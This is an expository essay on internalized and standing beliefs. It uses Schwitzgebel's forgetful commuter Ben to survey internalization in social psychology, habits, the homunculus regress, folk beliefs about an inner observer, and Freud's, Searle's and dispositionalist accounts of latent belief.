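# Internalized beliefs: whether they need a hidden subsystem, and how people become aware of them

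## What it means to have internalized a belief

To believe something is to take it to be true. At any moment, a person isn't thinking about nearly all of their beliefs, but still acts on them. For example, a driver stops at a red light without first reciting the rule. People say that someone has internalized a belief when it guides their reactions and conduct without their having to recall it first.

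Eric Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) describes a driver, Ben, who reads in an email that the bridge he normally takes to work will close for a month. He realizes at once that he will need another route, but the next day he drives toward the bridge and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. He makes the same mistake the day after, and we can suppose he continues to make it every morning. Ben is thirty, so old age doesn't explain it. He also forgets to leave extra time, and he persuades his spouse to pick up the dry cleaning although his new route goes right past the shop. In the version in Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Ben would sincerely tell anyone who asked that he is taking the roundabout way this week, so he hasn't lost the information.

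### The basic terms

Ben still believes that the bridge is closed when he is asleep. This is a standing belief, one that a person has while not thinking of it (philosophers also call it dispositional, or stored). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) compares this to the statement "Corina runs a six-minute mile", which can be true while Corina is asleep, as long as there are conditions under which she would run one.

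An occurrent judgment is the conscious act of taking something to be true at a particular moment. Ben makes one when he reads the email and another when the bridge comes into view.

Between those two moments, Ben drives as if the bridge were open. He seems to have an automatic attitude about his old route, meaning an evaluation or belief-like state that a situation triggers without intention or deliberation, whether or not the person is aware of it. Marley-Payne's phrase "belief-like" leaves open whether the state is really a belief. Some philosophers think it is not and give it a separate name, such as Tamar Gendler's "alief".

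Ben's explicit attitude, the one he reports when asked directly, is that the bridge is closed. To measure his implicit attitude, a psychologist would need to infer it from his performance on a task, using a test called an implicit measure. She might time how quickly Ben pairs pictures of the bridge with words for "open" and then with words for "closed". The Implicit Association Test, the best-known implicit measure, works roughly this way.

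The word "implicit" can be confusing because psychologists and philosophers use it differently. In social psychology, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, "implicit" and "explicit" refer to the kind of test, not to the form in which the mind holds the belief. Philosophers often use "implicit belief" for a belief that a person has never stored in that form but could quickly derive. For example, someone who believes that there are eight planets can derive that there are fewer than eleven. Neither sense means "unconscious". Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Kaipeng, is entirely convinced by the Stoics' arguments that death is not bad, yet he trembles on the battlefield. He could be fully aware that he does this, and Ben is presumably also somewhat aware of his own tendencies by the third morning.

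"Internalized" is a looser word than any of these, and people use it for at least three things.

### A norm taken over from others

In social psychology, the term "internalization" belongs to the study of influence. For his doctoral research, Herbert Kelman played seventh-graders a message about comic books that went against their own views, then had them write essays. He pressed some of them to side with the message, using strong instructions and an assured reward, and left others much freer. The pupils under pressure conformed more in their essays, but questionnaires from before and after suggested that the freer pupils changed their minds more. Public conformity and private acceptance seemed to be separate processes, but Kelman soon decided that two categories were too few, because religious converts and people subjected to "brainwashing" change their underlying beliefs, yet the new beliefs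 still depend on outside support.

Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, distinguished three ways people accept influence. People comply when they accept influence to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. They identify when they accept it to establish or maintain a satisfying relationship that is part of how they define themselves. They internalize when they accept it because the new opinion or behavior fits their own values.

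The experiment behind the article, later summarized in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006), tested whether these processes have different effects. Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as having control over rewards and resources, one as attractive, one as credible, and a comparison speaker as none of these. The students then filled in one questionnaire under the speaker's surveillance, one after being reminded of the speaker, and one with neither surveillance nor a reminder. Students who had heard the powerful speaker expressed the new opinion only under surveillance. Those who had heard the attractive speaker expressed it whenever they had the speaker in mind, and those who had heard the credible speaker expressed it in all three conditions.

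Suppose the city asks drivers to keep off a certain side street while Ben's bridge is closed. If Ben obeys only when a patrol car is parked there, he complies. If he obeys when he thinks of himself as one of the good neighbors on his block, he identifies. If he obeys alone at dawn because he cares about the people who live on the street, he has internalized the rule. Kelman adds that competing values and the demands of the situation can still override an internalized rule.

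Edward Deci and Richard Ryan brought the idea into self-determination theory, their theory of motivation. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) cite Kelman when they define internalization as turning an external regulation of behavior into an internal one. Kelman had treated internalization as a single category, but Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, set out a scale of how far a person has made a regulation his or her own, with examples mostly from schoolwork. A child who does homework only for fear of his parents is under external regulation. Under introjected regulation, the pressure is internal, and the child works to avoid guilt or keep up his self-esteem. Under identified regulation, he accepts the point of the task, like a boy who memorizes spelling lists because he wants to write. Under integrated regulation, at the far end of the scale, the person has examined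 the value and brought it into line with his other values and needs.

Introjection and integration both count as internalization here, but they feel quite different. Ryan and Connell (1989) found that elementary school children with more introjected reasons for doing schoolwork tended to put in more effort, but also to be more anxious and cope worse with failure, while those with more identified reasons tended to enjoy school more. In *Facilitating Internalization* (1994), Deci, Eghrari and colleagues tried to produce the difference in the laboratory by giving people a dull task and varying whether the experimenter offered a meaningful rationale, acknowledged their feelings and conveyed choice. These supports promoted internalization. Some people internalized the task without them, but they tended only to introject it.

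If anything, internalizing something in this sense takes more awareness. Kelman measured internalization with questionnaires, so the internalized opinions he found were ones people could report. For Ryan and Deci, a person must grasp the meaning and worth of a regulation to internalize it fully. In their later review, *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (2020), they define identified regulation as conscious endorsement. Even with introjection, the person feels pressure. Once a person has integrated a value, it may well keep influencing them without their attention, but that isn't what makes it integrated.

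### A practiced routine

When a pianist internalizes a fingering or a commuter a route, they form something close to a habit. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits a repeat performance*, characterize habit as rigid repetition of an action that can start without intention and run to completion with minimal conscious control. *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change* traces habits to associations between contexts and responses, which form when people repeat a rewarding action in a stable setting. Perceiving the setting is then enough to activate the response, and a change of intention has only a limited effect on it.

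That fits Ben rather well. The email changed his intention, but his driveway, his street and his first few turns stayed the same. It also reverses the example, because in this sense Ben has internalized the way to the bridge, while he has not practiced acting on the news that it's closed. Unlike a belief, a route can't be false, though it can lead somewhere he no longer wants to go.

The evidence that habits are unconscious is more mixed than the definition suggests. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016) suggested that people more often overlook habit than planning as a cause of their behavior, because planning often demands conscious attention and habit does not. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, found a similar gap in an online experiment on helping with 809 adults and a study of everyday coffee drinking among 112 American college students. Habit strength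 predicted what people did as well as inner states such as mood, or better, yet the participants' explanations emphasized the inner states. At the least, people can be wrong about why they have a routine while knowing that they have it, as the students knew they were drinking coffee. *The Phenomenology of Habits* (2018) goes further and rejects the standard definition as one-sided, arguing that awareness and intention play a vital part in human habits.

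### A belief that reaches conduct

Outside psychology, people mostly say that someone has internalized a fact when it has "sunk in" and the person lives as if it were true, as well as saying so. Desrtopa, a user of the online forum LessWrong, illustrated the difference with a parable, *Belief in Belief vs. Internalization*. A neighbor says there is an invisible, inaudible dragon in his garage. He has tested for it by sprinkling flour on the floor, where it leaves footprints. He also says that when it gets hungry it comes out and eats a nearby animal weighing over thirty pounds, which would explain why there are fewer dogs around. You ask to see the dragon. The neighbor agrees and opens the garage door, and the dragon eats him.

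The story is a reply to an older one in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Belief in Belief*, which builds on a parable by Carl Sagan. A man claims there is a dragon in his garage but has an excuse ready for every test. If someone proposes to listen for breathing, he replies that the dragon is inaudible. He expects exactly what anyone would expect of an empty garage. Desrtopa's neighbor, by contrast, sincerely holds a belief supported by good evidence and uses it to make predictions, but he doesn't use it to decide where to walk.

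Desrtopa gives the real-life example of a person who believes that feeding starving children would do more good than any other use of spare money, but who buys a nice shirt on sale. Desrtopa argues that this is not weakness of will, because the children never came to mind and so there was no struggle. As a test, Desrtopa proposes asking whether your actions make sense for someone who accepts, at a gut level, what you say you believe.

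The parable is a good definition by example, but it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of failure. Perhaps the neighbor never inferred that the dragon could eat *him*, in which case a friend could have saved him by pointing it out. Ben made this kind of mistake with the dry cleaning, since he never connected the new route with the shop. His mistake with the bridge was of the second kind, because he drew the right conclusion as soon as he read the email but still drove to the bridge.

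An internalized belief need not be hidden from its owner. The neighbor could still tell you all about his dragon if he had internalized the belief and moved out of the house, but he would no longer need to think about the dragon to stay away from the garage. "Internalized", used this way, means only that a belief can work without the person's awareness, which is a much weaker claim than that the person cannot become aware of it.

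### The puzzle

When Ben reaches the bridge, seeing it is enough to bring the belief back, so he doesn't have to read the email again. Something must have stored the belief while it was inactive during the drive, and something must have retrieved it when he saw the bridge.

People usually picture beliefs as items in storage. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this model, a representation with the content "the bridge is closed" goes into memory and is retrieved for active use in reasoning or planning. Philosophers sometimes speak figuratively of a "belief box". This model seems to require someone who knows what is stored, notices that a closed bridge matters to a man driving to work, and picks out that belief from thousands of others. That makes it very tempting to imagine a second knower inside the first, and people do so without meaning to propose a theory. For example,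 the LessWrong wiki's summary of *Belief in Belief* describes someone who claims to own a dragon, and takes his well-prepared excuses as a sign that "some part of their mind knows what's really going on".

That idea has trouble explaining Ben's case. If a part of him knew about the closure throughout the drive, it is hard to see why that part didn't alert him until the bridge was in front of him. Schwitzgebel considers whether one part of a person might believe something while another part believes the opposite. He asks how the parts would communicate and how far they would duplicate each other's attitudes, and calls such questions "quicksand". The idea also risks a regress, since an inner knower would need its own memory and some way of searching it.

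A single inner knower would do four things, and it helps to consider them separately because they need not have the same explanation.

One is how the belief is kept. It may be a stored item, as in the warehouse. Or there may be no stored item, and Ben's belief that the bridge is closed may consist of his tendencies to say so, to plan around it, to be surprised if a car drove across, and so on. On that view a belief is more like a personality trait, since an extravert doesn't need one particular inner state to be extraverted.

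Ben's belief governs his answers to questions but not his steering. An account of internalized belief has to explain how any belief guides action without an intervening thought, and why an old routine can take effect before the belief does.

How an internalized belief returns to thought is a separate matter. Schwitzgebel imagines that Ben might set out in a state where he will take the correct turn if the car in front does, and head straight for the bridge if it doesn't. If something that slight can decide his route, then whether he remembers depends greatly on which cues he meets, and perhaps very little on anything inside him searching for the right memory.

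The last question is how a person learns that they have an internalized belief. When Ben recalls that the bridge is closed, he remembers a fact about the bridge but does not yet learn anything about himself. For that, he needs to make a self-ascription, a judgment of the form "I believe that p". Suppose that on Friday he says, "I must still think of that bridge as open." He may have learned this through some form of introspection available only to him. Or he may have inferred it from the number of mornings he acted as if the bridge were open, in which case his spouse could have drawn the same conclusion by Wednesday and told him.

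## When an inner agent explains something and when it does not

We could explain how Ben remembers the email when he sees the bridge by imagining someone inside him who looks through his memories, finds the email and shows it to him. Philosophers call such a figure a homunculus, Latin for "little man". According to Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, the original homunculi were tiny preformed people that thinkers in the Aristotelian tradition placed inside the embryo to explain where the adult comes from. This explained little, because the tiny person already had the adult's form.

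### The regress

Theories of memory can make the same mistake. Robert Hooke, a 17th-century English natural philosopher, thought that ideas were physical things lying on coils in the brain, each in its own place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on memory points out that a store like this needs something to search it and retrieve the right item. *Reductionism ad absurdum* (Nizami, 2017) discusses a passage in which the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster warned that if we picture memory as a document archive, we also need a "little demon" to fetch the documents, and the demon needs a memory of where they are.

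In Ben's case, the argument goes like this:

1. Reading the email left a record in Ben that the bridge is closed.
2. For any record to have an effect, a reader must pick it out and understand it.
3. To pick out this record at the right time, the reader must know that Ben is driving to work, that his route crosses the bridge, and that cars can't cross closed bridges.
4. The reader can know these things only by having records of its own.
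5. By step 2, those records need another reader, who also needs records, and so on without end.

This endless series is vicious because each stage can't finish until the next one has. Ben can't recall the closure until his reader has recalled a few things about bridges, and the reader can't do that until its own reader has, so nobody ever recalls anything. The whole numbers are also endless, but that isn't a problem because we can count to three without first counting the numbers after it.

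The mistake is in step 2, specifically the word "any". A lock opens for one key and not for another, so it responds to the information in the key's teeth without understanding it. If one of the readers works like a lock, the regress stops there. Daniel Dennett makes the same point about vision. In a remark quoted on a Lancaster University page, he says the regress begins if a little man in your head watches a little screen "using the full powers of human vision". A little man with fewer powers might not need a screen of his own.

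Stopping the regress isn't enough. If Ben has only one inner reader, and that reader simply remembers things, there is no regress, but we have explained Ben's memory only by appealing to the reader's. Dropping the reader and letting Ben choose the right record himself doesn't help either. Critics quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that this is circular, because choosing the right record already requires the ability that the record was supposed to explain.

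Some philosophers avoid all this by rejecting step 1, since nobody has to read a record that doesn't exist. De Brigard (2020), in *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces*, describes Ludwig Wittgenstein asking why an event must leave any trace in the nervous system for someone to remember it later. But De Brigard argues that many facts about memory are much harder to explain without traces. Rejecting step 2 instead therefore seems better.

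### Ryle and Kenny

Gilbert Ryle found a regress of the same form in theories of intelligent action. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, which holds that people act intelligently by first considering a rule and then applying it. But a person can also consider rules well or badly. Ben might consider the rule "leave on time" when the one he needs is "turn left before the bridge". If every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of thought, he would first have to think about which rule to consider, and that thinking would require earlier thinking of its own, without end. Ryle concluded that it would be "a logical impossibility for anyone ever to break into the circle".

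Ryle could grant that people often think before they act. His argument requires only that some intelligent acts have no such thought behind them, and this is just what people have in mind when they say that someone has internalized a belief. (The argument is also separate from his own view that a belief is a disposition.)

Anthony Kenny named the homunculus fallacy in a 1971 essay. He applied the term to any reckless use of human predicates for things that aren't enough like humans, and he considered the literal little man only its most naive form. He started from Wittgenstein's remark that we can say only of a human being, or of something that behaves like one, that it sees or is conscious. Psychologists and physiologists ignore this when they write that the brain sees or decides. Kenny thought this way of talking was dangerous, though they usually defend it as a harmless teaching device.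 He granted that it is not strictly a fallacy, but he thought it led people into fallacious arguments. For example, someone might say that Ben's brain has the information about the bridge, then that his brain *knows* about the bridge, and then wonder why it didn't tell him.

### Less clever parts

The psychologist Fred Attneave thought the regress was easy to escape. He wrote in 1961 that we fall into it "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything". He even allowed a series of homunculi, one inside another, provided that each had some functions the next one in did not, so that less was left to do at each step inward.

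Jerry Fodor (1968) described a little man in the head who ties your shoes by following a rulebook for shoe-tying. Fodor treated the little man as a "representative pro tem", a placeholder for a set of instructions that a psychologist would eventually write out without mentioning any unexplained mental process.

Dennett developed the idea in *Brainstorms* (1978). He compared a flow chart of the mind to the organizational chart of a committee, in which each box is labeled with a job but not with how it is done. The psychologist then divides each job into several simpler ones, until the committee members only have to pick the larger of two numbers, or remember whether to say yes or no, and a machine can replace them. Dennett called this "discharging" the homunculi. He thought that a psychology that left any undischarged was "doomed to circularity or infinite regress".

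William Lycan's version has a team whose members are "individually more specialized and less talented". Figdor calls the approach homuncular functionalism and lists its conditions. The parts' abilities must be different from the one we want to explain and simpler than it, and the same must hold at each lower level until nothing mental remains.

"Recalling that the bridge is closed" sounds like a single act, but we can break it into smaller jobs:

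- **Matching.** Reading the email linked a pattern for the bridge to a pattern for "closed". One part measures how much of what Ben now sees overlaps with this pair, and another does the same for his usual route.
- **Comparing.** Another part receives the two scores and lets the higher one through.
- **Passing on.** The winning signal travels to the parts that control attention, speech and steering.

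In Ben's driveway, the usual route might score 9 and the email 2 (the numbers are made up), since he has pulled out of the driveway hundreds of times and the email didn't mention it. When the bridge comes into view, the email might score 8 and the route 5, and he groans and turns around. No part of this process needs to know what a bridge is. The part that picks the larger number would work the same way if the scores were for faces or tunes.

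This also explains why Ben got no warning during the drive. The email just had a low score.

The breakdown is a sketch, and the brain may well divide the work differently, but it shows that recalling something need not involve an inner reader who understands it. Saying that Ben's memory of the email became active at the right moment "because it was relevant" can accidentally reintroduce such a reader, since a part that could recognize relevance in general would have to be about as clever as Ben. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that models with separate stored items and a search process have trouble explaining how people can update relevant background knowledge automatically. The sketch easily explains why Ben forgot that he could pick up the dry cleaning, because "my route has changed" and "the shop is on my way" aren't much alike. It would have more trouble explaining how someone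 else thought of the shop at once.

### Two objections from opposite sides

Nizami argues that Attneave and Dennett have redefined the homunculus instead of getting rid of it. By definition, he says, a homunculus is as capable as its host, so a stupider one is something else under the same name. Dennett could agree, since he wants to end up with no homunculi of the original kind. Nizami's more interesting objection is that even the stupidest homunculus answers yes or no, which is a decision, and whole people make decisions. Joseph Margolis, whom Nizami cites, argued in 1980 that Dennett's stupid homunculi never get close to working without purposes or psychological states.

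In Ben's case, "decides" seems to be only a label. We could say instead that the stronger signal suppresses the weaker one and still explain when he remembers and when he doesn't. It is much harder to say how parts like these could add up to a thought that is *about* a bridge, or to the experience of suddenly remembering one, and showing that the regress can stop doesn't explain this. Leibniz raised the problem in 1714, when he wrote that if we walked into an enlarged thinking machine we would "only find parts that push one another".

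Figdor makes the opposite criticism, that the parts don't have to be stupider at all. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and nobody finds that explanation empty. Her psychological example is Sutton and Barto's 1981 model of learning, which involves anticipating and predicting. They meant it for whole animals but suggested that it might also apply to groups of neurons, and twenty years later Suri and Schultz used it to simulate actual neural activity. If neurons predict things in the same sense that dogs do, we still need to know what predicting is. Figdor thinks that makes the explanation incomplete, which is a lesser fault than being circular.

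She seems right, and her point fits the diagnosis above. Nobody claims that a molecule can vibrate only if something smaller is vibrating inside it. In the same way, a part of Ben could remember things without starting a regress, as long as it didn't need another rememberer inside it.

### Words for whole people, and the word "inside"

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker raised a different objection in 2003. They hold that psychological words apply only to whole people or animals, so saying that a brain remembers is nonsense, not merely false. They call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. On their view, Ben, not his brain, forgets the dry cleaning, just as a runner, not her left leg, wins a race.

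Dennett replied in 2007 that psychological words mean something weaker when we apply them to parts of the brain, which have only a "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" version of the abilities those words describe. Figdor thinks Dennett concedes too much, because he has to assume that the meaning changes before looking at how scientists use the words. "Rotates" means the same thing for planets, ballerinas and atomic nuclei, although each rotates in its own way.

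Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, separates two easily confused uses of psychological words, for whole people and for their parts. When we say that Ben believes the bridge is closed, we describe him as a whole person, and we expect him to be able to reason with that belief. When a vision scientist says that the visual system uses the slight difference between the two eyes' images to work out depth, she describes a part of a person, and nobody expects a child to know about retinal images in order to see depth. Drayson thinks it isn't obviously wrong to use psychological words for parts, and that such descriptions may eventually "bottom out" without a regress.

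Bennett and Hacker may be wrong that it is nonsense to say part of a person knows something, but they are right to be wary of what people might conclude from saying it. Part of Ben may carry information about the bridge closure, but it doesn't follow that this part knows the bridge is closed, with everything that knowing usually involves.

The word "internalized" has a similar problem. The American psychoanalyst Roy Schafer argued in the 1970s that internalization is a spatial metaphor and that people who use it never say what the thing is inside. Suppose a boy used to behave because his father was watching, and now he behaves when he's alone. Analysts would say that he has taken the prohibition inside himself, but a mind isn't a container, so the prohibition hasn't literally moved anywhere. Schafer thought that people do fantasize about taking others into themselves, and that psychoanalysts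 had mistaken the fantasy for an actual process. He wanted them to describe what the person does, such as the boy telling himself no.

By the same standard, saying that Ben hasn't internalized the closure only means that he doesn't yet drive like someone who takes the bridge to be closed. This description is clearer, but it doesn't explain what would have to change in Ben for him to start driving that way.

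### Why people believe in an inner observer anyway

The idea of an inner agent is attractive even though it explains so little. René Descartes thought that the soul considers information when it arrives at the pineal gland, a small organ near the center of the brain. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett argued that people who have given up on the soul often keep the rest of the picture. They imagine a place in the brain where everything comes together and becomes conscious, which he called the Cartesian theater. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio agreed that this picture was the common-sense view.

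In *The Cartesian Folk Theater*, Forstmann and Burgmer (2021) tested whether people think of consciousness as happening in one part of the brain, using six studies with 2,057 people in the US and UK. In one, 401 people saw the outline of a brain from the side and colored in the areas they thought contributed to their consciousness. They could fill the whole brain with one click, so the easiest answer counted against a single location. On average, people colored 26% of the brain, usually toward the front, and 92% of them colored a single connected patch. Another 377 people started with a brain that was already red and erased what they didn't want. They left 31% on average, and 82% left one patch. About half of this group said their main reason was a vague feeling they couldn't explain, and people who knew more about the brain didn't mark smaller or larger areas.

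A single patch is weaker evidence than it looks, because 89% of the people in the first study also drew one patch for the control of movement. They may have thought that the brain does each job in its own place. In a study of 406 people, participants even gave conscious thinking a larger and more spread-out area than unconscious thinking, which they tended to put at the back of the head.

In a closer test, 408 people colored the brain areas that they thought process a sight, sound, touch or smell, and the areas responsible for experiencing it. They put both in roughly the same region but colored less of the brain for experience (10%) than for processing (14%). They also drew experience as more tightly confined, although not for vision. That exception is odd, because vision is the sense that best fits the idea of a theater.

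The evidence about timing is also modest. When asked directly, 258 people leaned slightly toward saying that consciousness happens in a specific place (4.43 on a scale from 1 to 7) and only after the brain has finished processing (4.26). In the last study, 198 people used sliders to show when processing and experience start and stop. They placed the start and end of experience a little later than those of processing, but the two mostly overlapped.

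Forstmann and Burgmer asked where people think consciousness happens, and deliberately left aside whether people believe in an observer there. Someone can think that consciousness happens behind the forehead without believing in a little man there, and some neuroscientists also think that one area is mainly responsible for it. So the studies give some support to the idea that people believe in an inner theater, but they don't show that people believe someone is watching it. Interviews by Bertossa and colleagues (2008), which Forstmann and Burgmer cite, are more relevant to belief in an observer. In those interviews, 83% of people located the "I-that-perceives" at a precise point inside the head.

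Steven Byrnes, who writes about how the brain works, bases his account of where the audience comes from on the idea that the brain constantly builds models to predict what will happen next. A rock in your hand soon stops surprising you, but a live mouse never does, and you can't ignore it as you would television static. Byrnes thinks the brain handles this by treating surprisingness as a property of the mouse, although the surprise is in the observer. When we can predict the outcome of a creature's behavior but not the details, as when someone reaches for a cup of coffee and ends up drinking it, we see the creature as wanting something.

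When an idea appeals to you, plans for achieving it follow. You can't predict the plans before you think of them, but they tend to lead toward what appealed to you. From this pattern, the same kind of model produces an entity inside you that wants things and makes them happen, which Byrnes calls the Active Self. He thinks that the planning and deciding are real but that nothing in the brain corresponds to this entity. We place it in the head partly because we expect whatever moves a body to be in contact with that body, and partly because our culture tells us it's there.

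This is a hypothesis, and Byrnes gives rather thin evidence for cultural differences in where people locate the self. But it would explain why people are so tempted to infer a second agent in cases like Ben's. Byrnes notes that people attribute their deliberate actions to the Active Self, but not their reflexes, although the brain produces both. When Ben finds himself at the bridge again, he doesn't feel that he chose to go there. If he assumes that every action has an agent behind it, he will conclude that there must be a second agent inside him.

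### Three things a "hidden subsystem" could be

When people say that a hidden part of Ben is responsible, they could mean an **inner agent** that understands the bridge is closed, has its own aims and decides what to tell him. The regress doesn't rule out such agents, but it shows that they can't explain how understanding or remembering is possible in the first place. A passenger who knew about the closure and said nothing would explain a good deal about Ben's morning, even though we would have to explain the passenger's memory in the same way as Ben's. Figdor reports a related point by Margolis, that Sigmund Freud's complex unconscious did purport to explain patterns of behavior, and that the people who rejected it didn't do so because it was too clever. Jean-Paul Sartre's argument that a censor must know a belief in order to hide it is about this kind of agent.

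They could also mean a **specialized mechanism**, which does one narrow job without understanding what it is for. The matching part in the sketch above would be one, and so would the part of the visual system that works out depth. Ben could have hundreds of these, hidden from him only in the sense that he can't observe them at work.

Or there may be no separate part, only a different state of the same system. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the railroad nearby ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis explained the inconsistency by saying that his beliefs were in overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. This explanation doesn't require several agents inside Lewis. Similarly, Ben could be one person with one memory who is guided by the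 email when he is at the kitchen table and by his old route when he is driving.

These can be hard to tell apart from the outside. If someone blocked Ben's usual street, an agent that wanted him to reach the bridge should find another way, but we wouldn't expect that from a mechanism that only repeats a practiced route. Mechanisms and states are harder to distinguish. As Drayson explains, some theorists account for fragmented beliefs by proposing separate stores of information in the mind, while Schwitzgebel accepts that people are disunified but doubts that the separate stores exist. If Ben took the detour easily whenever he set out from the gym instead of home, both sides could say they had expected it.

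## How a belief is kept while no one is thinking about it

On the evening after he reads the email, Ben watches a film and doesn't think about the bridge. If his spouse asks during the credits whether the bridge is open, he says no without hesitating. He has learned nothing new about it in the meantime, so he must have kept something in him through the film that a man who never saw the email would lack. Philosophers disagree about what it is, and even about whether it belongs to his mind or only to his brain.

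### Freud's argument from latent memory

Freud thought a belief plainly belonged to the mind even when no one was thinking about it. He argued that an idea can leave consciousness and later return without our perceiving the thing again, so it must have existed in between. He called such ideas latent. In *The Unconscious* (1915), he added that consciousness holds very little at any one moment, so most of what we call conscious knowledge must be latent for long periods. Once we take all our latent memories into account, he wrote, "it becomes totally incomprehensible how the existence of the unconscious can be denied".

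Wakefield (2018), in *“Unconscious” as “Mental and Not Conscious”*, separates the *descriptive* unconscious, which covers any mental state outside a person's awareness at the moment, from the *dynamic* unconscious, which covers only what repression keeps out of awareness. Freud is famous for the dynamic unconscious, but Ben's belief during the film is unconscious only in the descriptive sense. Freud called states like it, which return easily to awareness, preconscious.

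Wakefield argues that Freud had a second case for unconscious mental states, built on ordinary waking life, although most commentators treat his case as an outgrowth of his work with patients. In Wakefield's view, Freud needed the second case because the theory of repression already assumes that mental states can be unconscious, so it can't prove that they can. Doctors at the time also disputed nearly everything about hysteria, and Freud's teacher Franz Brentano had warned against supporting a claim about unconscious causes with disputed facts. The second case starts from the undisputed fact that people remember things.

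The argument is weakest where it moves from "something lasted" to "something mental lasted". The philosopher James Mill had suggested that people can ignore a sensation, such as the tension in their muscles, so habitually that they lose the ability to notice it. His son John Stuart Mill agreed that this happens, but insisted that what remains outside awareness is only a physiological disposition. On this view, Ben would have no thought of the bridge during the film, only a brain in a condition to produce one.

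Freud replied to this objection in 1915 that it assumes the point in dispute, that only what is conscious is mental. He said we know almost nothing about the physical side of a latent memory, but can describe the memory in the same words we use for a conscious thought, such as "idea" or "intention". That is a good reason to keep using the words, but it hardly proves that they are literally true of a brain at rest. Freud himself wrote in 1933 that he would call latent states unconscious if it were certain that "in the condition of latency they are still something psychical".

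Freud had better cases than latent memory. One of his favorites was the president of a parliament who expected a stormy session and opened it by declaring it closed. The president's wish to be done with the session seems to have affected what he said while he wasn't thinking about that wish, whereas Ben's belief does nothing during the film. But a brain disposition could also cause a slip of the tongue, so Mill could accept this story. To rule out Mill's view, Freud needed an account of what makes a state mental. In the larger argument that Wakefield reconstructs, Freud answers that a state is mental because it represents something, and that a brain can represent things with or without consciousness.

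None of this requires a hidden subsystem in any strong sense. According to the argument from latent memory, the same belief can be conscious at one time and latent at another, and a single system can hold it in both conditions.

### Searle's connection principle

John Searle (1990) proposed a test for when an unconscious state counts as mental. His connection principle is that it must be accessible to consciousness, at least in principle. He argued for it roughly as follows:

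1. A mental state always presents its object under some aspect. Ben thinks of the bridge as his way to work, not as the oldest steel structure in the county, even if it is both.
2. Facts about neurons or behavior, described from the outside, never settle which aspect it is.
3. While Ben isn't thinking about the bridge, there is nothing in his head but neurons and what they do.
4. So if his belief has a definite aspect during the film, this can only be because his brain is able to produce a conscious thought that has it.

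Searle compared this to calling a liquid in a bottle poison. We name the liquid for what it can do, even when it isn't poisoning anyone. He therefore agreed with Mill about what lasts through the film and with Freud about what we may call it.

The principle excludes the fatty sheath around nerve fibers, which affects how people think but isn't a mental state, because nobody could become conscious of it as a thought. More controversially, Searle said the same of the reflex that keeps the image steady by turning your eyes to the left when your head turns to the right. He held that the mechanism only behaves *as if* it worked out the movement by following a rule. On Searle's view, Ben may have any number of specialized mechanisms, but they don't know or believe anything, and Ben can't contain an agent whose beliefs he could never become conscious of.

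The second step is open to doubt. Suppose Ben reads "the county's oldest steel structure is closed" and doesn't change his plans. His behavior seems to be evidence of the aspect under which he thinks of the bridge. If a brain state's interactions with other states can settle which aspect that is, consciousness isn't needed. The phrase "in principle" also raises a problem. Searle allowed that a state can still count as mental when repression or brain damage keeps it from becoming conscious. If we can imagine those obstacles removed, it isn't obvious why we can't also imagine a brain with extra connections that made the eye reflex's calculations conscious.

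### Belief as a disposition

Gilbert Ryle used dispositions to say what a belief is, whereas Mill had used them to avoid saying that anything mental persists. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle wrote that someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin tells others so, skates warily, shudders and imagines accidents.

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, makes the idea more precise. A disposition corresponds to a conditional of the form "if condition C holds, object O will (or is likely to) enter state S." Salt, for example, is soluble because it tends to dissolve when you put it in water. A *dispositional stereotype* is a cluster of dispositions that people associate with something. The stereotype for a hot temper, for example, includes being quick to anger and slow to forgive. To believe that p is to match the stereotype for believing that p closely enough,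 and in the respects that matter in the context.

Schwitzgebel includes three kinds of disposition in a belief: behavioral ones, such as Ben's tendency to say that the bridge is closed; phenomenal ones, such as Ben's readiness to feel surprise; and cognitive ones, such as Ben's readiness to conclude that his neighbor will need a detour too. He differs from the behaviorists by including the last two. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief.

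All of them hold only if other things are equal. Joe has beer in his fridge but is stingy with it, so he won't offer any to a guest and may even deny having it. We excuse him because, once the guest leaves, he behaves just like a man who believes there is beer in the fridge. If he had denied it with no motive and no misunderstanding, we would expect him to act against the belief in other situations too, and we would start to doubt that he held it. Ben's drive to the bridge is harder to excuse, which is why Schwitzgebel places him between believing and not believing.

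On this account, Ben keeps his belief through the film much as a glass stays fragile in the cupboard. Nothing in him has to store a copy of the sentence. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel imagines aliens who say there's beer in the fridge, go there when they want one, and are surprised if it's empty. He thinks we should count them as believing it without examining what is inside their heads. So the dispositional account commits him only to a state of the whole person. Specialized mechanisms may underlie that state, but they aren't what makes it true that Ben believes something.

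### Belief as a stored representation

Most philosophers of cognitive science think that whether someone holds a belief depends on what is inside their head. Jerry Fodor held that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation with a sentence-like structure. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend a version of this view and argue that the mind literally stores beliefs, in the same sense in which a computing system stores data.

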